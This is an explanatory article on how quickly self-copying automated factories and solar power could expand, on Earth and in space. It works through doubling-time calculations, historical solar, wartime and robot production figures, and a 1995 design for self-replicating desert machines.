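# How fast automated factories could expand industry and solar power, on Earth and in space

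## How the time for a build-out is calculated

A self-copying industry is a set of machines that makes more machines of the same kinds, along with the buildings, materials and power they need. The world's factories together already do this, but only because people design, run and repair everything in them. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots did all that work, an industry could put its whole output into its own growth. How long would industry or solar power then take to become a thousand times larger than today, or a billion times?

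NASA studied a lunar factory of this kind in 1980. Much of the recent interest comes from people who expect AI to take over human work within a few decades and want to know how physical production would then change. The designs differ greatly, but the same few calculations apply to all of them.

### Why workers set the pace today

A country that doubled its number of factories tomorrow would have no workers for the new ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the supply of workers has always limited physical production, because machines get cheaper but workers can't be manufactured. Since extra factories would stand idle, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

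The AGI in his title is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, and a robot is a capital good like a lathe or a truck. Factories can build as many robots as their materials and energy allow, so the workforce grows with the factories and doesn't limit their growth. He applies a growth model devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to US industry accounts and calculates that output could then double roughly once a year.

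### Counting the doublings

If the doubling time stays constant, the time for a build-out is

**time = start-up time + doubling time × log2(target / seed)**

The seed is the first set of machines, or the first amount of power, from which self-copying growth begins. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of target to seed is the number of doublings needed. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024 and thirty multiply it by about a billion, so a billionfold build-out takes only three times as long as a thousandfold one. Start-up time covers the work done before growth reaches full pace, such as building the first robot factories with ordinary labour.

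Many estimates are given as growth rates, meaning continuous exponential rates per year, rather than doubling times. The doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. A rate of 0.69 per year doubles a stock once a year, and a rate of 1 per year doubles it in a little over eight months.

In this example, the seed is the world's solar panels and the target is 1 petawatt (a thousand trillion watts). The panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Averaged over the year, nights included, that is 317 gigawatts (billion watts). The target is about 3,150 times as much, so reaching it takes 11.6 doublings. Solar generation has been doubling roughly every three years, and at that pace the build-out would take about 35 years. It would take 11.6 years with a doubling time of one year, and 11.6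 months with a doubling time of one month.

None of those figures includes start-up time, which matters more when growth is faster. In Binder's model of an economy that has just acquired AGI, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second time, partly because it is a large, capital-intensive part of the economy. With a one-year doubling time, the total would rise from 11.6 years to nearly 16 if the first two doublings took six years instead of two. If the doubling time after a four-year start-up were one month, the start-up would account for four-fifths of the total time.

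The size of the seed affects the build time much less than the doubling time does. In this example, doubling the seed saves one doubling, or 9 per cent of the time, while halving the doubling time saves 50 per cent. According to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026), panels generated 1,564 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, which is about 360 gigawatts on average. Using this newer figure as the seed shortens the build-out by less than a fifth of a doubling. A single megawatt that doubled every month would become a petawatt in two and a half years, while the entire existing fleet, doubling once a year, would need more than eleven.

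Seed size does matter when the seed has to be launched by rocket. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) names seed mass and doubling time as the two factors that determine a space factory's usefulness. It estimates that about 50 doublings would produce a colony with 10^19 tons of structure and machinery around the Sun, which implies a seed of roughly 9,000 tons. At one doubling a year, that would take 50 years. Using a seed a thousand times lighter would add ten years, whereas increasing the doubling time to three years would add 100.

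### When the doubling time changes along the way

The formula assumes that a huge industry copies itself as quickly as a small one, but there are reasons to think the huge one could be faster or slower.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues the pessimistic case. It treats output as proportional to capital raised to some power. Growth is steadily exponential only if that power is exactly 1. If it is even slightly less, each added machine yields a little less than the one before and growth eventually fades. If it is more than 1, output accelerates toward infinity.

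This objection is mathematically correct, but a build-out has a finite target, so its effect depends on how much growth has slowed by the time the target is reached. Ignoring wear and tear, a power of 0.95 makes a thousandfold expansion take about a fifth longer than exponential growth would, and a billionfold expansion about three-quarters longer, which is tolerable. With a power of 0.7, the thousandfold expansion takes more than three times as long and the billionfold one about eighty times as long. Assessing the objection therefore requires an estimate of how fast returns diminish. It matters far more for plans to surround the Sun with collectors than for plans to cover deserts with panels.

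The main reason to expect acceleration is Wright's law, the observation that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production. The fall is typically 10 to 20 per cent across industries, and for solar panels it has been at least 20 per cent. If the doubling time also fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about four and a half years instead of ten. This assumption must fail at some point, because it implies infinitely many doublings within five years. Standard growth models also tend to predict acceleration. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that automating labour lets workers, capital and ideas all grow along with the economy, and that growth speeds up because a larger economy also innovates more.

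Wright's law, however, describes cost, and much of a solar panel's cost is labour and capital. A panel can therefore become much cheaper without a matching fall in the energy or glass needed to make it. The doubling time of a self-copying industry depends on energy, glass and machine time, so a learning curve for prices is only weak evidence about it.

### Closure

The calculation so far assumes that the industry makes everything it needs. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that an industry makes for itself, and at full closure it imports nothing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides the requirements for full closure into matter, energy and information, meaning that the system has to make all its parts, power the work and control it. According to NASA's 1980 study, the factory must also make enough of each part and make them fast enough.

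Suppose a lunar factory weighs 100 tonnes, doubles in mass every year and has to import 5 per cent of the mass of every new machine from Earth. Its yearly imports then double too. The first doubling takes 5 tonnes of imports. After ten doublings the factory weighs about 102,000 tonnes, and the next doubling takes 5,120 tonnes of imports. After twenty doublings, the next takes more than 5 million tonnes. If rockets could deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, exponential growth would stop at around 20,000 tonnes, after seven or eight doublings, and the factory would then grow by a constant 20,000 tonnes a year.

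High closure still helps a lot at the beginning. Early studies of space manufacturing estimated closure of 90 to 96 per cent. At 96 per cent, only 4 per cent of the mass of new machinery has to be launched from Earth, 25 times less than if all of it were. The parts that still have to be imported are sometimes called "vitamin parts", and microchips are the usual first example. Freitas and Merkle quote the explanation that chipmaking takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. A small factory that made its own chips would have to copy all that equipment at every doubling.

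Human labour can be a vitamin part too. Binder considers the case in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen can move over to it, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. That is 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by then. If they were not, the number of workers would again limit how fast production could grow.

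### Energy payback time

If an industry generates all its own energy, the energy payback time of its power sources limits how fast it can grow, even if nothing else does. This is the time a power source needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026 on how fast an automated economy could grow, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day, for a payback time of ten days.

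If all of that energy goes into new panels, each panel pays for a tenth of another panel every day, and each new panel starts doing the same. The stock grows by at most 0.1 per day, which means a doubling in about seven days. (It is seven and not ten because the early copies contribute before the ten days are up.) In general:

**highest growth rate = 1 / energy payback time**

Free robots and perfect software would not raise this ceiling, because the panels would still have to supply the energy to make their replacements and any additional panels. A small solar industry can grow faster than its energy payback time allows for a while by using energy from other sources, such as coal or gas power for its furnaces. Once solar supplies most of the world's energy, those other sources are too small to sustain that growth.

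Diverting energy to other uses lowers the growth rate in proportion. Open Source Ecology's *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution* gives an example with an energy payback time of half a year and half the output going into making more panels. The growth rate is then 0.5 / 0.5, or 1 per year, and 1 megawatt becomes 20 terawatts in 17 years. Large silicon solar plants currently have an energy payback time of about a year, so they would need at least about eight months to double even if all their output went into expansion.

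### Lags

Payback time doesn't account for when the energy is used. A smelter uses energy weeks or months before the finished panel delivers any power, and a half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. The lag is the delay between committing materials or energy and getting working equipment from them.

The simplest model has one sector, whose capital would grow at a rate *a* if new machines entered service the moment the industry committed the materials. With a lag, the machines that start work today come from what the industry set aside some time ago, when it was smaller. If it grows at rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(-g × lag), and so

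**g = a × exp(-g × lag)**

The unknown *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so one can solve it by guessing a value, putting it in on the right, and repeating with the result until the value settles. With *a* at 1 per year, a six-month lag lowers *g* to about 0.70 per year and raises the doubling time from 0.69 to about 0.99 years.

The lag slows faster-growing industries more. If the machines become ten times as productive but the lag stays at six months, the growth rate rises less than fourfold, and the industry doubles in about three months. Without the lag, it would double in 25 days. Another tenfold improvement only about doubles the growth rate, which cuts the doubling time to six or seven weeks. The industry then doubles four times during a single lag, and shortening the lag speeds growth more than improving the machines does.

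The lag is shorter than the construction time because materials arrive throughout construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the effective lag at roughly half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the lag would be a little under three months. In the one-sector model, with *a* at 1 per year, a three-month lag gives a doubling time of 0.85 years.

### How much power there is to grow into

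World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025 (Energy Institute, *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*), an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Much of that energy is lost as waste heat from burning fuel, so an all-electric economy of the same size would need less. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 120 petawatts. The Sun's output is 3.86 × 10^26 watts, about three billion times what the Earth absorbs.

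The table applies the doubling formula to each of these, starting from the 317 gigawatts of 2025 and leaving out start-up time.

| Target | Average power | Doublings | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 terawatts | 5.9 | 18 years | 5.9 years | 6 months |
| One petawatt | 1,000 terawatts | 11.6 | 35 years | 11.6 years | 12 months |
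| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 120 petawatts | 18.5 | 56 years | 18.5 years | 19 months |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.86 × 10^26 watts | 50.1 | 150 years | 50 years | 4.2 years |

A petawatt is about fifty times the power the world uses now and less than 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Solar panels could never turn all of that sunlight into electricity. Covering all land with the lightweight panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would yield about 6 petawatts, a little over 14 doublings from today. Further growth would have to happen on the oceans or in space.

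## How fast solar panels, wartime goods and robots have been scaled up

World production of solar panels grew from 238 megawatts in 2000 to about 810 gigawatts in 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in 25 years, all achieved with human labor, and almost exactly the number needed to get from the panels of 2025 to a petawatt. For several years at a time, solar manufacturing has come close to doubling every year, as Binder's automated economy does, and some wartime industries grew faster than that.

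### Solar panels since 2000

*Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025), written for the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme (IEA PVPS), gives panel production and factory capacity back to 1993. *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026) adds preliminary figures for 2025, and IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) gives yearly installations since 2010. The doubling times below are calculated from those figures. Manufacturers rate panels by their peak output in full sun, but the world's panels deliver about an eighth of their rating when averaged over days and nights.

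| Period | Panels made per year (gigawatts, peak) | Production doubled every | Factory capacity doubled every | Installations doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.24 to 1.5 | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | – |
| 2005–2011 | 1.5 to 37 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | – |
| 2011–2020 | 37 to 179 | 3.9 years | 3.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 2020–2023 | 179 to 612 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 2023–2025 | 612 to 810 | 5 years | about 6 years | 3.4 years |

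Public policy explains much of the uneven growth. Several European governments supported solar power generously in the 2000s, which made installations boom, but then cut the support because they feared the cost. Production barely grew between 2011 and 2013. The rapid growth after 2020 came mainly from private investment in Chinese factories. Installations rose 93 per cent in 2023, 28 per cent in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2025.

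IEA PVPS estimates that the world installed 698 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, while the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026) counts 511. IEA PVPS regards 608 gigawatts as certain and adds 90 from expert estimates. The addition is needed largely because official Chinese figures rate many large plants by their maximum alternating-current output, which is lower than the rating of their panels. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects installations to fall by 8 per cent in 2026, the first drop in over twenty years, after policy changes in China (*Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025*).

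For expanding the power supply, total installed solar capacity matters more than yearly panel production. Installed capacity grew 31 per cent in 2025, to 2,973 gigawatts, although production grew only about 12 per cent. Because panels last for decades, capacity would keep growing even if production stayed flat, but it would grow by the same amount each year, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

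### Why solar growth slowed

The world's solar panel factories could have made more than 1,400 gigawatts of panels in 2025 but ran at less than 60 per cent of that capacity, so a shortage of factories didn't cause the recent slowdown. At full output, they could match the capacity of all the panels now installed in a little over two years.

Solar panel makers have been losing money. Masson and colleagues cite a price of 7.8 US cents per watt at the end of 2024 and an industry estimate that panels cost about 9.5 cents per watt to make. PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025) reports that two large producers discussed a $7 billion fund to buy and close a third of China's capacity for making polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. According to IEA PVPS, the main obstacle in a growing number of countries has shifted from the price of panels to permits, grid connections and the risk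 of producing power that nobody can take.

The five-year doubling time since 2023 is a poor guide to how fast an automated industry could expand, because such an industry would use its own panels to power its own factories and wouldn't need customers or, in a desert, much of a public grid. The 16-month doubling time of 2005 to 2011 is a better guide to how fast manufacturers can expand when they can sell everything they make. But the solar industry could then buy all the glass, steel, electricity and labour it wanted, because the economy was thousands of times its size.

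The record of solar growth is also largely China's. China made 80 per cent of the world's panels in 2025. Its share of earlier production steps was even higher in 2024, at 93 per cent for polysilicon and almost 97 per cent for wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells. An estimate that takes solar's growth as typical therefore assumes Chinese conditions for building factories and finding suppliers.

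Solar employment has grown almost as fast as installations. Masson and colleagues estimate that it rose 26 per cent, from 7.2 million jobs in 2023 to 9.1 million in 2024, while installations rose 29 per cent. At the 2024 ratio of workers to installations, installing a thousand times as much each year would take about 9 billion workers, more than the world's population. Two years of data are limited evidence, and a larger industry would surely automate more of the work, but a thousandfold expansion clearly can't happen with anything like today's labour per unit of capacity.

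### Prices and silver

Panel prices fell by 26 per cent for each doubling of cumulative shipments between 1976 and 2025, according to the industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026). Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the years chosen. TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* cites 40.7 per cent for 2006 to 2024. Some of the steep recent fall came from manufacturers selling below cost, and in 2025 the price rose by about a cent, to 9 cents per watt.

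If Wright's law held at 26 per cent for ten more doublings, panels would cost less than half a cent per watt. That is impossible with today's materials, because the silver alone costs more than that. Cells use silver for the fine lines that collect the current. In 2024 cell makers used 197.6 million ounces, or 17 per cent of world silver demand, to make 753 gigawatts of cells. That is about 8 milligrams per watt, which costs 2 cents at $80 an ounce.

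There isn't enough silver either. If all the silver the world used in 2024 had gone into solar cells, cell production could have risen about sixfold, or two and a half doublings.

Manufacturers are now redesigning solar cells to eliminate silver. Its price rose from about $30 an ounce in January 2025 to almost $114 a year later, then fell back to the $80 range. At those prices, Kaizuka and Okazaki note, silver paste makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the production cost of the most common type of cell. The paste supplier DKEM began mass-producing a high-copper paste in October 2025, and the panel maker LONGi announced that it would start mass-producing cells with copper-based contacts in the second quarter of 2026. Silver use for the same volume of panels fell in 2025 for the first time in several years, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). Manufacturers had already cut polysilicon use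 from 5.6 grams per watt in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024 by making wafers thinner, wasting less in slicing and making cells more efficient.

A material limit calculated from today's design can therefore be much too low. But redesign takes time, and fast growth leaves little time for it. An industry that doubled every three years would take nearly eight years to grow sixfold. One that doubled every month would take eleven weeks, so it would need the copper version ready before it started growing.

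### Wartime production

Wartime production is a better comparison than solar panels for a world where people suddenly want as many robots as they can get. In a war the government buys everything, whereas solar companies had to find buyers. Denain and Rivière (2026) make the wartime comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They imagine that robots become able to do most manual work, and estimate how quickly production could then grow. One of their methods extrapolates from current growth and past demand shocks. The other is based on how long new factories take to build and which parts would run out.

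The figures for past shocks are yearly multipliers, so 2.8 means that output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column converts the later multiplier into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
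| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

With 1940s technology and human workers, American industry doubled its output of complicated machines every six to eight months. This is a reason to hesitate before calling a one-year doubling time physically absurd. But much of the speed came from converting existing factories. Car factories switched to making military vehicles, using workers, machine tools and steel that were already there. An economy doubling all its industries at once could not grow this way, because it would have no spare industry to convert.

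Scaling up synthetic rubber was closer to building an industry from scratch. Its multiplier is the highest in the table, partly because production started from almost nothing, but the increase still took four years with the government paying. Production can start much sooner when a product is simple and doesn't need a purpose-built plant. Artisan workshops began making first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, without conventional factories, and output reached more than 2 million a year.

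Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a demand shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The range depends on which cases are chosen, since rubber gives a factor of 4.65 and the drones only about 1.2. They then apply the range to robots. Drone production of all kinds currently doubles every 33 months, a yearly multiplier of about 1.29. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.8, or a doubling every 14 months.

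### Robots today

Robot production as a whole has a doubling time of about three years, averaged across the categories that Denain and Rivière examine. The separate estimates are very far apart:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
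| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The six-month figure for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is easier than going from half a million to a million, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Extending the trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, since companies buy those for inspection and security. Chinese makers also sell quadrupeds for over 90 per cent less than the American firm Boston Dynamics, with entry-level models at about $1,600.

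By contrast, the eight-year doubling time for robotic arms understates how fast production could grow. Factories already made close to hundreds of thousands of arms a year in the 1990s, and the market has grown slowly since, apart from a surge when China expanded its manufacturing in the 2010s. This growth reflects how many arms car and electronics companies wanted, so it provides little evidence of how many the makers could have produced.

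If demand jumped by as much as it did in the historical cases, output of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

### Factory buildings and gearboxes

A new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build if cost were not a constraint, rather than the more typical 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, is one of the best comparisons because assembling cars resembles assembling humanoids. Western companies can save time by converting car plants. Ford, for example, switched its Louisville factory from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

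These delays matter even with unlimited demand, because output can't rise far above its current trend until the first new factories open. They also slow growth afterwards. If the lag is again half the construction time, an industry that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year doubles every 10 or 11 months with Chinese building times and about every 15 months with Western ones.

The factories also need parts. Denain and Rivière listed the main components of each kind of robot and divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number one robot needs. Most components are plentiful, including batteries, bearings and wiring. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them.

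The scarce parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, gearboxes between a motor and a joint that trade speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the kind that carries the load in joints such as the hip. Each humanoid in the calculation uses six, which caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, lead to the same cap, because manufacturers make 2 million a year and each robot uses four.

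The reducer limit of half a million humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025, or five doublings, which would take two and a half years at the current pace. It assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world, including those that now go into other machines. Supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would limit output to 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws to 1.5 million and servo motors to about 4.5 million, though the supply figures behind these three limits are probably too low.

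These numbers depend heavily on the robot's design. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software.

Reducers are also much easier to make than microchips, because their tolerances are micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current expansion plans alone, and grow 10 to 30 times under a demand shock. So the cap of 500,000 applies to the next few years' production and, like the limit that silver sets for solar panels, is not permanent.

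### Robot output at the end of 2030

Suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. If output then grew as it did in historical shocks, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's estimate, based on factories and parts, is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production growth.

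They call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, which would mean output doubling every 9 to 12 months over the three years. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. Output would then have to double every 6 to 8 months, about as fast as American wartime production of tanks and fighters. Anything above 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year. They consider 100 to 200 million drones achievable, since drone makers can expand before large new factories open.

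All of this assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out AI that directs it, and mostly set aside robots that build robots. They expect robots building robots to shorten the timelines once many capable robots are at work, but not in the first few waves of production.

Their own staffing figures support that expectation. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. At the much higher staff density that the robot maker Agility plans for its RoboFab plant, the same output would take nearly 800,000 people, which is still few compared with the car or solar industry. Replacing all of them with robots would barely raise production in 2030, because the reducers and the unfinished buildings would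 still limit it.

Those counts cover only workers in the final assembly plants, not the people who make motors, machine tools, steel and electricity. At higher output, finding enough of these other workers becomes the larger problem. At 10 million robots a year, making a billion would take a century. Making a billion within a few years would mean expanding the mines, smelters and power stations along with the robot factories, and there would be no larger economy to draw the workers from.

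## A 1995 design for self-copying solar machines in the desert

In *Exponential growth of large self-reproducing machine systems* (1995), the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a small industry whose machines would dig up desert soil, separate it into metals and silicon, and use these to build more machines and solar panels to power them. The paper calls the machines auxons, after the Greek word for "to grow". Their population would double every three to six months.

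*Robot, Build Thyself*, a 1995 magazine article by Bass based on interviews with Lackner and Wendt, traces the idea to a 1992 conversation about turning carbon dioxide from the air into rock. The job would take more machinery than anyone could afford to buy, so they concluded that the machinery would have to build itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, the inspiration was a 1970 suggestion by the physicist Freeman Dyson about rock-eating machines that multiply in a desert. Lackner and Wendt worked out a chemistry and a growth rate for such machines, but didn't draw blueprints. They were looking for a bottleneck that would make the idea impossible, and they didn't find one.

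### The colony

Auxons measure 10 to 30 centimetres and weigh about 20 kilograms. There is about one for every 10 square metres of desert. They run only on ceramic tracks, which form a grid of one-metre squares and carry electricity from the solar panels. Digger auxons scrape an inch of soil off the ground, and transport auxons take it to electric ovens. Production auxons shape the metals from the ovens into parts and panels, and assembly auxons put these in place. Eight-metre-long kilns among the tracks make new pieces of track.

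No single auxon can copy itself, but the colony can, because it contains every specialized machine needed to build the others. Freitas and Merkle call this the "unit growth" or factory model. It lets each machine be simple, and the robots run on tracks, so they don't have to navigate across sand.

### Separating soil into its elements

Ordinary soil contains the main industrial metals, but at low concentrations and mostly combined with oxygen. It is about 5 per cent iron, for example, compared with 30 per cent for a good ore. Removing the oxygen takes a lot of energy. Aluminium smelters make the job easier by mixing aluminium oxide with cryolite, a fluorine compound that halves its melting temperature. Fluorine is scarce in soil, so Lackner and Wendt did without it and used more heat. Their process has ten steps, of which these are the main ones:

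1. Silicon goes into a furnace with the soil. It takes the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium, which come off as liquids or gases. The silicon itself turns into quartz (silicon dioxide).
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, leaving silicon and carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminium from its oxide.
3. Carbon monoxide reacts with hydrogen to give carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen.

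The silicon, carbon and hydrogen then go back into the process, so the colony needs an outside supply only at the start. The process separates the ten most common elements in desert soil and uses only chemicals made of those elements.

Some of the reactions need temperatures of up to 2,300 °C. Bass reports that industry had already extracted all of these metals with heat at some point. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon instead of cryolite, and it worked but cost too much to run.

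Freitas and Merkle are more doubtful. Hot hydrogen escapes easily through furnace walls, and Lackner and Wendt themselves rated the potential for leaks at 1,800 °C as very high. Leaked hydrogen could explode in air. Other researchers rejected this kind of chemistry in favor of dissolving soil in hydrofluoric acid, which works at lower temperatures, gives purer products and wastes less heat. But the acid contains fluorine, so a colony using it would have to recover almost all of the acid from every batch.

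### Why the machines use only common elements

An inch of soil weighs about 40 kilograms per square metre, including about 2 kilograms of iron. If the soil has the same share of copper as the average for the Earth's crust, it contains only about 2 grams of copper per square metre. An auxon with a kilogram of copper in its motors would need all the copper in 20 tonnes of soil, an inch-deep layer covering 500 square metres. According to McKendrick's *The Original Sky Scrubber*, Lackner and Wendt planned to redesign or eliminate parts that needed copper or platinum. Hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen would come from air and rainwater.

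Low concentrations in the dirt matter to a growing colony because it has no energy to spare. Freitas and Merkle quote the paper's warning that processing much more material than the colony uses would "drastically inflate the energy requirements" and slow its growth. Bass writes that low concentrations don't matter to a system with unlimited energy, because it can process more dirt, and that may be true of a finished colony.

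### How long the growth would take

According to Bass, a colony of a million square kilometres would produce 25 times the electricity the world generated in the mid-1990s. That implies about 38 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Deserts receive an average of roughly 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, so the colony would turn about 15 per cent of its sunlight into electricity. Today's commercial panels convert more than 20 per cent, but panels would have to cover most of the ground for the colony as a whole to reach 15 per cent.

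The table applies the doubling formula to a colony that starts at the size of an American football field, about 5,350 square metres, which would produce 200 kilowatts.

| Area covered | Average power | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico (8,300 square kilometres) | 0.3 terawatts | 20.6 | 5 years | 10 years |
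| A million square kilometres | 38 terawatts | 27.5 | 7 years | 14 years |
| North America (25 million square kilometres) | 950 terawatts | 32.1 | 8 years | 16 years |

After 7 to 14 years of growth, the colony would cover a million square kilometres and produce twice as much power as the world used in 2025. Kolbert (2017), in *Can Carbon-Dioxide Removal Save the World?*, reports Lackner and Wendt's calculation that an array of this size could, within five years, remove all the carbon dioxide people had ever emitted. The rock made from that carbon dioxide would cover Venezuela to a depth of about 45 centimetres.

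Bass's timing doesn't agree with the formula. He says the colony would double every six months and could cover the continent in ten years, but at that rate it would cover only about two-thirds of White Sands in that time. Covering the continent in ten years would require doubling every 3.7 months. That is within the range Freitas and Merkle report, so the article may have combined figures from two cases.

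### Whether the colony has enough energy

To double every six months, the colony would need an energy payback time of at most 8.7 months, and to double every three months, at most 4.3. Those limits include the energy needed to make the tracks, kilns and auxons as well as the panels. Large solar plants today have a payback time of about a year, so the auxons would have to do better while starting from dirt instead of the rich ores and clean quartz that manufacturers use now.

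By a rough calculation, the colony could double in six months, but with little energy to spare. At 38 watts per square metre, it has about 860 megajoules to build each new square metre if it doubles every six months, and 430 megajoules if it doubles every three. Removing the oxygen from ordinary soil takes at least 14 megajoules per kilogram, or 560 megajoules for the top inch of a square metre. Before any furnace losses, that is two-thirds of the energy available for doubling in six months, and more than is available for doubling in three. The colony can save a lot of energy by leaving much of the soil as oxides, since ceramic tracks and glass don't need the oxygen removed. Even so, doubling in three months would take a very light colony and efficient furnaces.

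Freitas and Merkle plot the copying time of various replicators against their mass, with a trend line that rises with the fourth root of mass. The auxons, at 20 kilograms and about 4.6 months, fall close to the line, as does NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory, at one year. This is weak support for the auxons' growth rate, because nobody has built either system. The chart also uses the mass of a single auxon, although it takes a whole colony to make a copy.

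### Growth at the edge

A colony spreading over the ground may not grow exponentially for long. Freitas and Merkle explain that machines in the middle soon have neighbours on every side and no room for copies. Only machines at the boundary can still multiply, so the colony's size then grows with the square of time.

Auxons could partly avoid this by sending parts outwards along the tracks. But a circular colony of a million square kilometres has a radius of 564 kilometres, and for it to keep doubling every six months, its entire edge would have to advance by more than a kilometre a day. If the edge could advance by only 100 metres a day, exponential growth would end after about ten years, when the colony was roughly the size of White Sands, and reaching a million square kilometres would take another 14 years. Starting many separate colonies would avoid most of that delay, but the auxons would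 need a way to travel beyond their tracks.

### Electronics, control and repair

Bass describes the system as having full closure, but Freitas and Merkle find that the paper shows this only for the process chemicals. It doesn't specify which elements the auxons are made of, or the composition of the crucibles, furnaces, heat sensors and chip-making plant.

The chip plant is the most serious omission. Bass lists computer chips with rods and cogs among the things the colony could make from its materials with "no conceptual difficulty". In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) see chips and other electronics as the reason nearly full closure is so much easier than full closure.

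Importing the electronics would work at first, since a colony the size of a football field has only about 535 auxons. A colony of a million square kilometres would have 100 billion, half of them built during the last doubling. If each needed one camera, the colony would have to import 50 billion cameras in six months or less, while the world makes about 7 billion a year. It would need its own electronics industry long before it reached that size.

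Solar cells present a similar problem because they need very pure silicon. Manufacturers now purify it with chlorine compounds, and chlorine isn't among the ten most common elements in ordinary soil. The colony would need another way to purify silicon, or it would need to bring in chlorine and recycle it.

The control system needs little computing power by 1995 standards. Each auxon senses nearby conditions and reacts in a simple way, such as by working faster or slower, without a central computer. People could monitor the colony by satellite and reprogram machines, and a radio signal could switch off the solar panels to stop everything. The colony mostly replaces broken auxons instead of repairing them, and recycles them in a furnace. The other auxons take a different route around damaged track.

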